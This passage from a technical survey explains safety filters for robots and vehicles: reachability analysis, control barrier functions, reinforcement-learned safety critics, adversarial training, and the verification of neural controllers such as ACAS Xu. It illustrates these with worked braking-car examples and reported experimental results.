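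Under the standard theorem, failure is unavoidable from any state with a value of exactly zero, but Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) showed in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that this can be wrong. In their counterexample, an object moves steadily toward a single forbidden point while the controller and the disturbance both push it sideways. The disturbance must always push at full strength, either left or right. If the controller does nothing, the disturbance therefore pushes the object off line, and the controller can then keep it there. The object never hits the point, even though the value is zero. The theorem holds if the failure set includes its own boundary and the disturbance can produce every effect that lies between any two of its possible effects. A designer can avoid the issue by switching at a small positive value, which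 also allows for numerical error.

### Correcting actions gradually

Repeated switching between the driver and the filter can make the ride jerky. Suppose the road is dry. The filter brakes fully at 16.7 m, the car slows faster than in the worst case, and its value becomes positive. Control returns to the driver, who coasts until the value drops to zero and the brakes come on again. Wabersich and colleagues recommend keeping the fallback active for a short time after each switch. If that time is too short, the repeated switching continues, and if it is too long, the driver rarely has control.

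A control barrier function limits how fast the system may approach the boundary. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive throughout a safe set, and from every state in that set some available control must satisfy

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all. The filter looks for the control closest to the one the driver wants that still satisfies the condition. For many systems this is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve in real time.

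The car's safety value can serve as its barrier function. With h = p − v²/6 and α(h) = h per second, the condition on the worst road becomes −v(1 − u) ≥ −h, or u ≥ 1 − h/v. At 10 m/s, the filter starts to require braking at 26.7 m. If the car is still doing 10 m/s, it requires half braking at 21.7 m and full braking at 16.7 m. The stop is smoother than if the filter intervened only at 16.7 m, but the driver's choices are restricted 10 m earlier. Choosing α(h) = 5h delays the first correction to 18.7 m and makes it more abrupt.

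Wabersich and colleagues compared the two kinds of filter on a simulated pendulum balancing upright, with a motor too weak to rescue it from every position. Computing the safety value on a grid of 101 by 201 points took about a minute on a laptop. The resulting filter still chattered somewhat. A hand-designed barrier function removed the chatter but had a noticeably smaller safe set.

Any function that meets the condition works, but there is no general method for finding one, and limits on the controls make the search much harder. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, tested several candidate functions on a simulated car driving round a track. With one standard construction, which ignored the limits on the car's acceleration, the car finished only 68 of 100 runs without a collision. That function was not a valid barrier function for the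 car, so the safety guarantee did not apply. The same filter had no collisions when it used a safety value computed on a grid.

### What must be known first

The guarantee depends on four assumptions.

**The guarantee assumes that the controller knows the exact state.** Suppose the car's distance sensor reads 2 m too long. The filter starts braking when the true gap is 14.7 m, and on the worst road the car hits the obstacle at 3.5 m/s. If the designer knows that the error never exceeds 2 m, braking 2 m earlier prevents the collision.

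A hidden state can be a more serious problem than a measurement error. Suppose an obstacle blocks either the left lane or the right lane, and the sensor cannot tell which. Both situations have a positive value, because a driver who knew where the obstacle was could steer round it. But the action that is safe in one causes a crash in the other. The equation uses the best control for each state separately, which a controller cannot do if it cannot tell the states apart. Lin and colleagues note that dropping the assumption changes the structure of the game, so adding perception error to the list of disturbances is not enough.

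The guarantee holds only if the model is right and the disturbance stays within its bound. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and the designer assumes it can brake at 5 m/s². The filter then waits until the car is 10 m from an obstacle before braking. If the road allows only 3 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. A wider bound protects against this but shrinks the safe set. Allowing for ice, where the car can brake at only 1 m/s², would force the filter to intervene at 50 m. If the bound includes the possibility that the brakes do nothing, only a stationary car is safe.

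Even a small modelling error can take a real system past its limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier-function filter flown on a modified F-16 fighter in September 2024. The filter blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, giving the manoeuvre more weight as the margin shrinks. In 14 tests the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits but exceeded its acceleration limit by fractions of a g. The filter had kept its commands within bounds, but it relied on a model in which the aircraft follows commands without overshooting, and the real aircraft overshot. The excess acceleration did no harm, and a small buffer would probably have prevented it, but the engineers could size that buffer only because they could measure the error.

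**The designer can write down the failure set.** For the track, Wang and colleagues took the smallest of the margins to the edge and to the limits on speed and turning rate. An obstacle missing from g has no effect on V, so the fallback policy may steer straight into it. A robot in an unfamiliar building faces this problem constantly. Wabersich and colleagues describe a navigation system that treats all unexplored space as an obstacle and updates its safe set as the robot explores. This works for walls, which the robot can see once it gets close enough, but not for collapsing floors, which can look just like firm ones.

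**The state has few enough dimensions.** A computer usually solves the equation on a grid of states, and each new state variable multiplies the number of grid points. The track car has five variables (two for position, plus heading, speed and turning rate), and its grid had about 159 million points. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables on standard hardware, unless the system has special structure to exploit. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) called direct use of the method intractable in most cases, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) says its own method is limited to small systems for the same reason.

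Faster hardware has done more to speed up the computation of safe sets than to increase the number of variables they can include. Engineers used to compute the safe set once, over minutes or hours, and store it, so the guarantee lapsed if the wind or the obstacles changed. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) recomputed a three-variable safe set 112 times a second on one graphics processor. With four variables, they recomputed it 61 times a second on a coarse grid of 31 points per variable, but a grid of 51 points took 0.22 seconds, too slow for most control loops. A robot can therefore keep its safe set up to date if it has a simple model and receives information about what has changed.

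Larger systems need a simpler method that avoids the grid. The F-16 filter, whose model had eight variables, simulated the backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state and checked that the turn would stay within the limits. This check is conservative because it rejects states from which only some other manoeuvre would stay within them.

Another option is to compute the safe set for a simpler model and have a second controller make the real system follow that model. Wang and colleagues did this for a simulated race car with seven variables, using a model with four. The car avoided collisions in 98% of runs, and in all runs after the researchers shrank the safe set slightly. They could not readily calculate how closely the second controller would follow the simpler model, so they chose the buffer by testing. Their result is therefore a measured success rate, not a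 proof of safety.

A walking robot with 12 joints has 36 variables, which are its joint angles and speeds and the position, orientation and motion of its body. This is far too many for a grid, since even ten grid points per variable would require 10³⁶ points in total. Neural networks can approximate the safety value for systems of this size, but without the grid method's proof that the error goes to zero as the grid becomes finer.

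## Can reinforcement learning find the safe set when the equations cannot be solved?

Unlike a grid method, reinforcement learning works only on the states a robot reaches in simulation. It also needs no equations of motion, because the simulator supplies the next state. This makes it an obvious candidate for estimating the safety value of a robot with 36 variables, but ordinary reinforcement learning estimates a different quantity.

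### Learning a minimum instead of a sum

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, while the safety value is the smallest margin along the way, so the two can rank behaviours in opposite orders. Suppose the reward at each step is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle, counted as negative inside it. A robot that stays 3 m away for four steps collects 12. A robot that stays 5 m away for three steps and then ends up 1 m inside the obstacle collects 14, so training would favour the second behaviour even though it ends in a collision.

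A designer can fix the sum by changing the rewards it adds up. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) subtracts 1 at the first failure, ends the run there and gives no other reward or penalty. If the motion is deterministic, the best possible total is 0 from every state in the safe set and −1 from every other state. This total identifies the safe set but not the margin of safety, and the learner gets feedback only when it fails.

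Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, changed the update itself so that it tracks a minimum. Leaving disturbances aside for now, their equation is:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

With γ = 1, this is the equation that the grid method solves. To learn it from samples, a network called a safety critic estimates Q(x, u), the value of taking action u in state x and acting as safely as possible afterwards. Each time the simulator moves the robot from x to x′, training nudges Q(x, u) toward

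(1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }

The highest Q in a state is its safety value, and the action that achieves it is the fallback. Fisac and colleagues learned safe sets this way for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, three times the practical limit for grids.

The discount is there because the undiscounted equation has false solutions. Suppose no margin is ever below −100 m and a network assigns every state a value of −100. The smaller of g(x) and −100 is always −100, so the equation holds everywhere and training changes nothing, although the values are useless. The grid method avoids this by starting from V = g.

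With γ below 1, repeated updates lead to the same answer from any starting point. If two sets of ratings differ by at most 10 m in any state, picking the best action cannot increase that difference, and neither can taking the smaller of a rating and the present margin. The update then multiplies the result by γ, which shrinks the difference and makes the update a contraction. If γ is 0.9, the two sets differ by at most 9 m after one update and by less than 10 cm after 44. If γ is 0.9999, the same reduction takes about 46,000 updates.

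### What the discount distorts

The term (1 − γ) g(x) counts a state's present margin toward its value, however bad its future. In the earlier example, the car travelling at 10 m/s on the slippery road, 15 m from an obstacle, has a true safety value of −1.7 m. With one-second steps and γ = 0.99, the discounted value is −1.4 m, which has the right sign. With γ = 0.9 it is +1.0 m, and a filter would treat the car as safe even though it cannot avoid the obstacle.

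The discount applies at every step, so a faster controller needs a γ closer to 1. At 50 steps a second, even γ = 0.99 puts the car's value at about +4.8 m, while 0.9999 brings it back to −1.6 m. A common compromise is to start training with a low γ, which speeds up convergence, and raise it gradually.

Two papers from 2026 remove the distortion altogether. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recovers the exact backward reachable tube from a running cost. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, keep the minimum but discount the future margins themselves. For avoiding failure, a simple version of their update is:

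V(x) = min{ g(x), γ · max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

A margin k steps ahead is now multiplied by γᵏ, which is positive, so its sign never changes. With γ = 0.9 and one-second steps, the doomed car's score is −1.1 m, which is correctly negative. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their update is also a contraction for systems with known dynamics and no disturbance.

Their version gives exactly the right boundary for the safe set, but a neural network would need very small errors to find it. Discounted margins shrink toward zero over an unlimited future, so every safe state has a value of exactly zero, and a state whose crash is far off has a value barely below zero. At 50 steps a second with γ = 0.99, ending up 1 m inside an obstacle ten seconds from now counts as −0.7 cm.

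### Reaching a goal without failing

A robot can often stay safe by doing nothing. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extended the discounted equation to tasks with a goal. Let l(x) be positive inside the target set and negative outside it. With positive values meaning success, the equation becomes:

V(x) = (1 − γ) min{ l(x), g(x) } + γ min{ g(x), max{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) } }

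The robot succeeds if it is already at the target or can move to a state from which it can still reach it, provided it does not fail on the way.

In this version, discounting gives a conservative estimate of the set. We can see why by treating 1 − γ as the chance that the run stops at the current step. A run that stops early counts as a failure in the reach-avoid equation unless the robot has arrived, whereas in the equation of Fisac and colleagues it counts as a success if nothing has gone wrong yet. Hsu and colleagues prove that for any γ below 1 the discounted set lies inside the true one, and that under mild conditions it grows to fill the true set as γ approaches 1.

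They also compared this equation with a sum of costs, using a simulated particle that had to reach a box without hitting obstacles. The sum worked well only with a suitable collision penalty. In a layout with two thin obstacles, policies trained on sums of costs still hit the obstacles when the particle started below them, while the reach-avoid policy made mistakes only near the edge of the solvable region.

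The proof of caution applies only to the exact solution, and the guarantee did not hold for trained networks. Hsu and colleagues counted a false success whenever the critic predicted success but the learned policy then failed. The false-success rate was 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars, 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a chase between two cars.

They therefore stopped relying on the critic's value estimate. Their filter now accepts an action only if a simulation of that action, followed by the learned policy, succeeds. If the simulator is exact, the filter never accepts an action after which the learned policy would fail, and a poor policy only makes it reject more actions.

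### Training against an adversary

A single simulated run leaves out the pushes and slips a real robot encounters. The safety value accounts for them by assuming the worst disturbance at each step, but nobody can calculate that disturbance for a complex robot. ISAACS, which Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac introduced in 2023, trains a second policy to find the worst disturbance.

Three networks learn together. The fallback policy chooses actions that raise the critic's value, the adversary chooses disturbances that lower it, and the critic learns from the outcome. Its training target is

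(1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), Q(x′, u′, d′) }

where u′ and d′ are the choices of the fallback and the adversary in the next state. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues use a later method of this type. Their adversary sees the robot's action before responding, as in the standard reachability game, and learns faster than the fallback so that it can keep up. The theory behind the method guarantees convergence only to a local equilibrium, where neither side gains from a small change. A very different attack could still succeed.

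Gameplay filters, which Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues described in 2025, use the adversary while the robot is running. Before the robot carries out a proposed action, its computer briefly simulates that action, followed by the fallback playing against the adversary. If the simulated robot avoids failure, the real one carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

A gameplay filter tests the robot's actual fallback, so an error in the critic's estimate alone cannot make the filter approve an action. But surviving the match shows only that the fallback can withstand this adversary for the length of the match. A filter that used Shi and colleagues' first adversary, which missed falls that a better one found, would have approved actions it should have rejected. The match must also end in a state where the robot is known to be able to stay safe, such as a standstill. Otherwise, the robot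 may fail later.

### A jump that has to end well

Oh and colleagues tested learned filters on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables. The robot had to jump a 25 cm gap, land and stay safe on the far side while an adversary pushed its body from any direction with up to 30 newtons. The task policy only made the robot walk toward the far side, so the filter had to turn the walk into a jump.

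An avoid-only filter's objective does not include getting the robot across, and a reach-avoid filter's objective does not cover what happens after it arrives. The reach-avoid-stay filter learns two values in turn. The first identifies the states on the far side where the robot can remain safe indefinitely. The second uses those states as the target and counts arriving on the far side in any other state, such as too far off balance to recover, as a failure. At each step, the filter changes the walking policy's action as little as possible while limiting how fast the relevant value falls, much like a control barrier function.

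Each filter ran for 1,000 simulated episodes:

| Filter | Avoided failure | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid-only | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reach-avoid | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reach-avoid-stay | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The reach-avoid-stay filter was about as safe as the filter that almost never crossed, so the added goal reduced safety little, if at all, here. Simulated car races gave a similar result. The avoid-only filter completed 98.2% of races without a collision but averaged only one overtake per race. The reach-avoid-stay filter completed 98.0% without a collision and averaged 9.6 overtakes.

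Oh and colleagues prove that, if the values are exact, their filter keeps success possible from almost every state where it was initially possible, under any allowed disturbances. The proof does not guarantee that the robot will ever jump, since a task policy could delay the jump forever. It also assumes that the filter has the full state, whereas the robot's networks received five recent frames of sensor readings and a map of nearby ground heights. The 13% of episodes that failed may reflect errors in the networks or starting states from which no controller could have succeeded. Nobody can compute the true set for a system with 36 variables, so it is unclear which explanation is right. A real Go2 also made the jump, but Oh and colleagues give no success rate for it.

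### States that training rarely visits

Training improves average performance over the conditions that the designer samples, while a safe set has to be correct everywhere, a mismatch that So and colleagues call fundamental. Suppose a robot starts in an awkward position once in 10,000 runs. A policy that fails only from that position still succeeds in 99.99% of runs, so training does little to correct the failure. The same failure would be serious in a safety filter, which matters most in the unusual states that a competent task policy seldom enters.

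Training on the worst condition instead of the average one can fail because in some conditions no policy can avoid a crash. If an adversary can choose a severe snowstorm and a high starting speed, every policy crashes and gets the same score, so the policy learns nothing about the snowstorms it could survive. The designer would have to restrict the adversary to survivable conditions, and finding those is the original problem.

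Feasibility-Guided Exploration, a method from So and colleagues, estimates the survivable conditions while it trains the policy. It relies on the fact that one safe run proves a condition is survivable, whereas a crash may only mean that the policy is still poor. Training uses a mix of ordinary samples, conditions that no policy has yet survived, and conditions that an earlier policy survived but the current one handles badly.

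In one test, a simulated one-legged robot had to avoid falling through a small gap between two platforms. Once the policy could handle the flat ground, the method took about a third of its samples from the gap, and the policy eventually learned to stay safe there. An existing method that also favours informative starting states sampled the gap less and never did. Across the physics-simulator tasks, So and colleagues report over 50% more coverage of difficult conditions than the best earlier method.

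For that figure, So and colleagues counted a condition as survivable only if at least one of the tested methods survived it, so a condition that none survived does not count against any of them. The method also assumes that the same actions always produce the same result, but with random disturbances, one safe run might be luck.

### Learning a task inside a filter

A filter that overrides a policy might seem bound to hold it back. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not, as long as:

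- every run starts in the safe set
- the filter replaces every action that could leave the safe set and no others
- the same filter stays in place after training
- rewards are bounded, and neither they nor the dynamics change over time

Under these conditions, the best policy trained inside the filter earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails. The filter does not change safe actions, so any policy that never risks failure earns the same reward with or without it. Every policy also behaves safely inside the filter. Training there therefore chooses from the same behaviours as a direct search for the best safe policy.

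Under the theorem, requiring safety may still reduce reward, since a policy that occasionally crashes might collect more. The theorem also does not cover conservative filters. A car whose filter allows for ice will always brake early, however long it trains.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, one among pillars and one inside a walled square. With a filter that simulated each action before accepting it, the car had no safety violations in five training runs per task, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of policies trained without a filter. A filter that relied on the critic's value allowed some violations, though fewer than training without a filter. The simulating filter had the advantage that this car can always stop safely, which many robots cannot do, such as one in mid-jump.

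Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, tested a harder case, in which two simulated four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Policies trained inside a learned filter won 76.5% of their games, compared with 37% to 56% for four methods trained without one. Adding the same filter to those four after training improved their safety by 3 to 22 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a version with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter after training cut the win rate of the best of the four from 68.1% to 46.0%. Its policy had never learned to work with the filter and kept proposing actions that the filter rejected.

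These games are strong evidence for using the same filter in training and deployment. But the filter was far from perfect, since even the policies trained with it broke a safety rule in 10% of games, so the games do not test whether a perfect filter would have no drawbacks. Against a human opponent, the real robot succeeded in 7 of 10 rounds as attacker and 7 of 10 as defender. The best alternative succeeded in 5 and 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

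### Why a converged network proves nothing

The convergence proofs apply to a table that stores a separate value for each state and updates every entry repeatedly. A neural network shares its parameters among all states, so an update that corrects the value at one state can make the value at another less accurate. When the network's training curve levels off, more training of the same kind has stopped changing the results much, but the network may still be wrong in states that the samples missed or against a disturbance that the adversary never found.

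Even a network that nearly satisfies the equation in every state can have the wrong safe set, because small errors add up along a path. Suppose the critic for the braking car makes 50 decisions a second with γ close to 1, and rates each state 2 cm higher than its rating of the next state justifies. An error of 2 cm would look small on a training chart, but over the 3.3 seconds the car needs to stop, the errors add up to about 3 m. The critic then rates the car that is 15 m from the obstacle at roughly +1.5 m and so counts it as safe, although it cannot stop in time. In general, an error of ε in the equation can produce an error of up to ε/(1 − γ) in the value. Raising γ makes the equation's solution more accurate, but it also raises this limit, so a small training error is weaker evidence that the critic's values are right.

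In *Safe Score Matching*, Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) treat their learned safety critic as an approximation and judge the resulting policy by experiment. A safety guarantee would require a separate check of the trained network that covers the states and disturbances training never sampled.

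## How can a learned safe set or controller be verified?

A verifier can check a trained network alone or together with the machine it controls. Checking the network alone might show that it always commands a turn when another aircraft is dead ahead, but the aircraft could still collide if the turn comes too late or the next command reverses it. A proof of safety has to cover the whole loop, in which each command changes the machine's state and the new state determines the next command. Such proofs usually assume the true state is known. Certificates over beliefs about the state, or for unfamiliar environments, raise further problems.

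### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it advises a weak or strong turn left or right, or no turn. Its designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a large table. Researchers then compressed an early prototype of the table about a thousandfold into 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons.

In 2017, researchers proved properties of individual networks, for example, that a network commands a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Each proof covers every input in the stated range but only one command, while an encounter can last more than two minutes.

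Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the aircraft stay apart. They made the task easy by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every command instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They counted it as a failure if the two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

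Their method works backwards from failure, as reachability analysis does. They divided the failure states into about 1.27 million pieces and calculated which states could have led to each piece one second earlier. They then ran the networks on those earlier states to find which ones would have produced the command needed to reach the piece, and repeated the process until they ran out of earlier states or reached the start of an encounter. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid to keep the number of network runs finite.

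Within about a minute, the search found encounters that ended in failure, and the original, unrounded networks failed in them too. In one, a faster intruder approached from behind, and the system turned the slower aircraft back into the intruder's path as it was moving out of the way. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the failure, just as the measured angle to the intruder wrapped from −180° to 180°. Both failures occurred with perfect sensors.

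Random simulation rarely finds such cases. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters contained about 17 failures on average. When they started at different altitudes, most batches of 1.5 million contained none. In 150 million of these encounters, every aircraft that failed was flying slower than 350 feet per second, while the backward search found a failure at 964 feet per second.

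Bak and Tran obtained a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies only to networks with rounded inputs, so an aircraft that relied on it would have to round the network's inputs in flight.

### Why loops are harder than networks

Modern tools for checking a single network calculate bounds on its output over a range of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the network meets the requirement, the tool splits the range, or splits cases inside the network, and calculates new bounds for each part. Graphics processors can handle many parts at once, so this works for fairly large networks.

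In a closed loop, loose bounds at one step carry over into the next. Suppose a vehicle is up to 1 m off its path in either direction and the controller always commands a correction exactly opposite to the error. The next error is zero, and the vehicle stays on its path. But a tool that bounds the error and the correction separately gives a range of −1 to 1 m for each, and therefore −2 to 2 m for the next error. The computed range doubles at every step and reaches 1,024 m in either direction after ten steps.

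A tool can avoid this by encoding the network, the motion and all the time steps as one set of constraints, but the resulting problem is too hard to solve for large networks. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write that scalability "remains the central obstacle" and that the best solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and dynamics of real autonomous systems. Their tool treats the equations of motion as extra layers of the network, so it can use the fast single-network methods while tracking how each step depends on the last. It improves significantly on earlier tools.

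Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* and still call the verification of even single networks an open problem. The ACAS Xu networks are still among the benchmarks. One difficulty is that many proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while real computers round. Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by loosening the property slightly, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. The organisers tightened the rule in 2026. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that engineers can express only a limited range of properties formally.

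### Bounding the error of a learned safety value

A designer can also verify the learned safety value instead of the controller. If the network's error never exceeds 1 m, every state with a learned value above 1 m is safe. Finding the worst error is difficult because the true value is unknown.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) do this in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*. Their network estimates the safety value V(x, t) for a period that ends at time T, and they put limits on two errors that a computer can check:

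- e1 limits how far the network's value at time T differs from the failure function g, which is the correct value at that moment.
- e2 limits how far the network violates the reachability equation at any state and time.

The solver dReal then searches for a state and time at which either error exceeds its limit. It works on the formula for the whole network, so a result that no such point exists proves that the limits hold everywhere in the chosen region, including between the training samples. If the solver finds a counterexample, training resumes with a tenth of the samples drawn from nearby, and the solver runs again. A counterexample can be a false alarm caused by the solver's numerical tolerance.

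The network's error then follows from how long the violation can accumulate. A network that violates the equation by at most e2 is an exact solution to a slightly different game, in which the margin gains or loses up to e2 every second. With T − t seconds left, this can change the score of any run by at most e2(T − t). The controller and the disturbance might play differently in the altered game, but if no run's score changes by more than this amount, neither does the best score the controller can guarantee. The mismatch at the end adds at most e1. The true value therefore lies within

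e1 + e2(T − t)

of the learned one, as long as the system stays inside the region that the solver checked.

Suppose the braking car's network has e1 = 0.1 m and e2 = 0.2 m/s, and five seconds remain. Its error is then at most 1.1 m. States rated above 1.1 m are safe for those five seconds, states rated below −1.1 m are doomed, and the proof does not show which of the states in between are safe. The faulty critic from earlier was off by 2 cm at each of 50 decisions a second, so its e2 is about 1 m/s. Over 3.3 seconds its error could reach 3.3 m, so its rating of +1.5 m for the doomed car would not show whether the car was safe.

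Solanki and colleagues demonstrated the method on an object that accelerates along a line, with two state variables, a period of one second and a network of 16 neurons. They tightened the total error limit in steps:

| Error limit | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 23 minutes | proved |
| 0.27 | 22 seconds | counterexample |
| 0.27, after retraining | 46 minutes | proved |
| 0.243 | 92 minutes | proved |
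| 0.219 | 4 minutes | counterexample |

Further training could not get the error below 0.219, so the best proven limit was 0.243. Each successful 10% reduction doubled the solver time. Larger networks also make the formulas harder to solve. This is a serious restriction because networks for learned reachability often have over a thousand neurons, even for simple systems.

### Proofs for values learned by reinforcement learning

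CARe does not apply directly to values learned by reinforcement learning, which satisfy a different equation. *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to them. The paper uses the running-cost version of reachability, in which a state scores below zero if the system can reach the target set from it and exactly zero otherwise. For the same object on a line and a network with two layers of 40 neurons, dReal proved that the equation's error was at most 0.1 throughout a square region. With the paper's discount rate, this means the score is also wrong by at most 0.1.

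The paper also describes a second method, which checks the one-step update of reinforcement learning instead of the continuous equation. This method multiplies the one-step error by the factor 1/(1 − γ) discussed earlier. The paper's γ is about 0.95 per step, so the one-step error would have to be below 0.005 to prove the same limit.

The result is much less useful for proving that a system avoids failure than for proving that it can reach a goal. If the network is accurate to within 0.1, a learned score below −0.1 proves that the target is reachable. But true scores never exceed zero, so learned scores never exceed 0.1, and none of them can prove that the target is unreachable. If the target is a failure set, the certificate can identify doomed states but cannot certify any state as safe. The proof also requires the equations of motion, which reinforcement learning does not need for training.

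A safety filter can tolerate errors in the learned value as long as it never rates a state as safe when failure from that state is unavoidable. Without disturbances, two conditions are enough to ensure this: the learned value must never exceed the current margin, and in every state rated safe, some control must keep the value from falling. Jang and Xiao (2026) build their training around these conditions in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*. They prove that the usual training objective favors overestimating safety. A function can satisfy the reachability equation everywhere except along thin creases, where random samples almost never land, and still lie above the true value, but it cannot lie below it.

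Jang and Xiao's method penalises only violations on the unsafe side, searches for the worst ones, and otherwise rates as many states safe as it can. It had almost no collisions in simulations of a three-variable car, and far fewer than other methods with a ten-variable quadrotor. The trained network is a better candidate for a proof than an ordinary network, but Jang and Xiao do not claim that it meets the two conditions everywhere, and this still has to be proved.

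Others have completed proofs for larger problems than the object on a line. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, 2024) obtained formally verified safe sets for all nine tasks in a benchmark of common control problems, partly by training networks into a form that is quicker to verify. *Certifiable Deep Learning for Reachability Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) reduces the work by checking only states near the robot's current state while the robot is running. This made certificates usable on a real racing drone with 12 state variables, twice the practical limit for grids. A local check may still fail while the robot is running, and the robot then needs another way to stay safe.

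### Testing a safe set by sampling

A designer who can accept a small probability of error does not need to analyse the network at all. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw N starting states at random from the learned safe set, simulate the fallback policy from each one and count the failures, k. The designer chooses a failure rate ε to rule out and a confidence parameter β, which is the accepted chance that an unrepresentative sample makes the conclusion wrong. If

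Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

then, with probability at least 1 − β, no more than a fraction ε of the set is unsafe. Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N runs fail.

The sum is the probability of k or fewer failures in N runs if the true failure rate were exactly ε. A higher rate would make that result even less likely. When the sum is tiny, either the failure rate is below ε or the runs produced a very improbable result.

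If no run fails, only the first term remains, and the condition is (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. For a failure rate of 1% and a confidence parameter of 0.00001:

N ≥ ln(0.00001) / ln(0.99) ≈ 1,145.5

The designer therefore needs 1,146 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the same guarantee takes 1,418 runs. Raising the confidence by making β a hundred thousand times smaller only doubles the number of failure-free runs, to 2,292. Lowering the failure rate to 0.1% with the original β takes 11,508 runs, about ten times as many.

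The main advantage of sampling over exhaustive proof is that the number of runs required does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables. The same 1,146 runs are enough for a braking car or for a walking robot with 36 variables.

An earlier version of the test, in Lin and Bansal's *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), accepted no failures. After any failed run, it raised the safety threshold to the highest rating that a failed state had received and sampled again from the smaller set. One badly misrated state could therefore eliminate a large part of the safe set. Allowing some failures lets the designer accept a weaker guarantee in order to certify a larger set. For three simulated cars avoiding one another, a problem with nine variables, lowering the guarantee from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the certified set by about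 45%. In a rocket-landing problem with forbidden zones, no part of the learned set could be certified at 99.99% until Lin and Bansal retrained the network on the outcomes of simulated runs.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is another way to turn a sample into a guarantee. It uses held-out examples to set a threshold that errors on new examples of the same kind will exceed at no more than a chosen rate. Suppose a network predicts where a robot will be one second from now. A designer measures its error on 99 held-out examples and takes the 90th smallest error as the threshold. If the next example comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. The argument does not depend on how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

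Lin and Bansal apply conformal prediction to a safe set by ranking simulated runs by their worst margin. They prove that this gives exactly the same binomial bound as their sampling test.

### What the percentage covers

The guarantee applies to starting states drawn from the same distribution as those in the test. Suppose 99% of a car's learned safe set is correct and all the errors lie in a thin strip along its boundary. A random start falls in the strip once in 100 runs. But a filter that intervenes only at the boundary takes over in that strip every time, so the fallback could fail every time it is used, even though the certificate is valid. The designer could instead sample the states in which the filter takes over, but those change with the task policy.

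A system with a dangerous flaw can also receive a sampled certificate if the flaw is rare. With the same confidence parameter of 0.00001, 17 failures in 1.5 million encounters would certify the ACAS Xu networks to a failure rate below 0.003%, even if one of those failures is the encounter in which the system turns its own aircraft into danger.

The guarantee also depends on the simulator. If the simulated road is always dry, no number of runs will reveal that the car cannot stop in time on a slippery one. Lin and Bansal test without disturbances and leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Testing with random disturbances can miss the worst case, as the adversarial tests of walking robots showed.

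### When the dynamics are unknown

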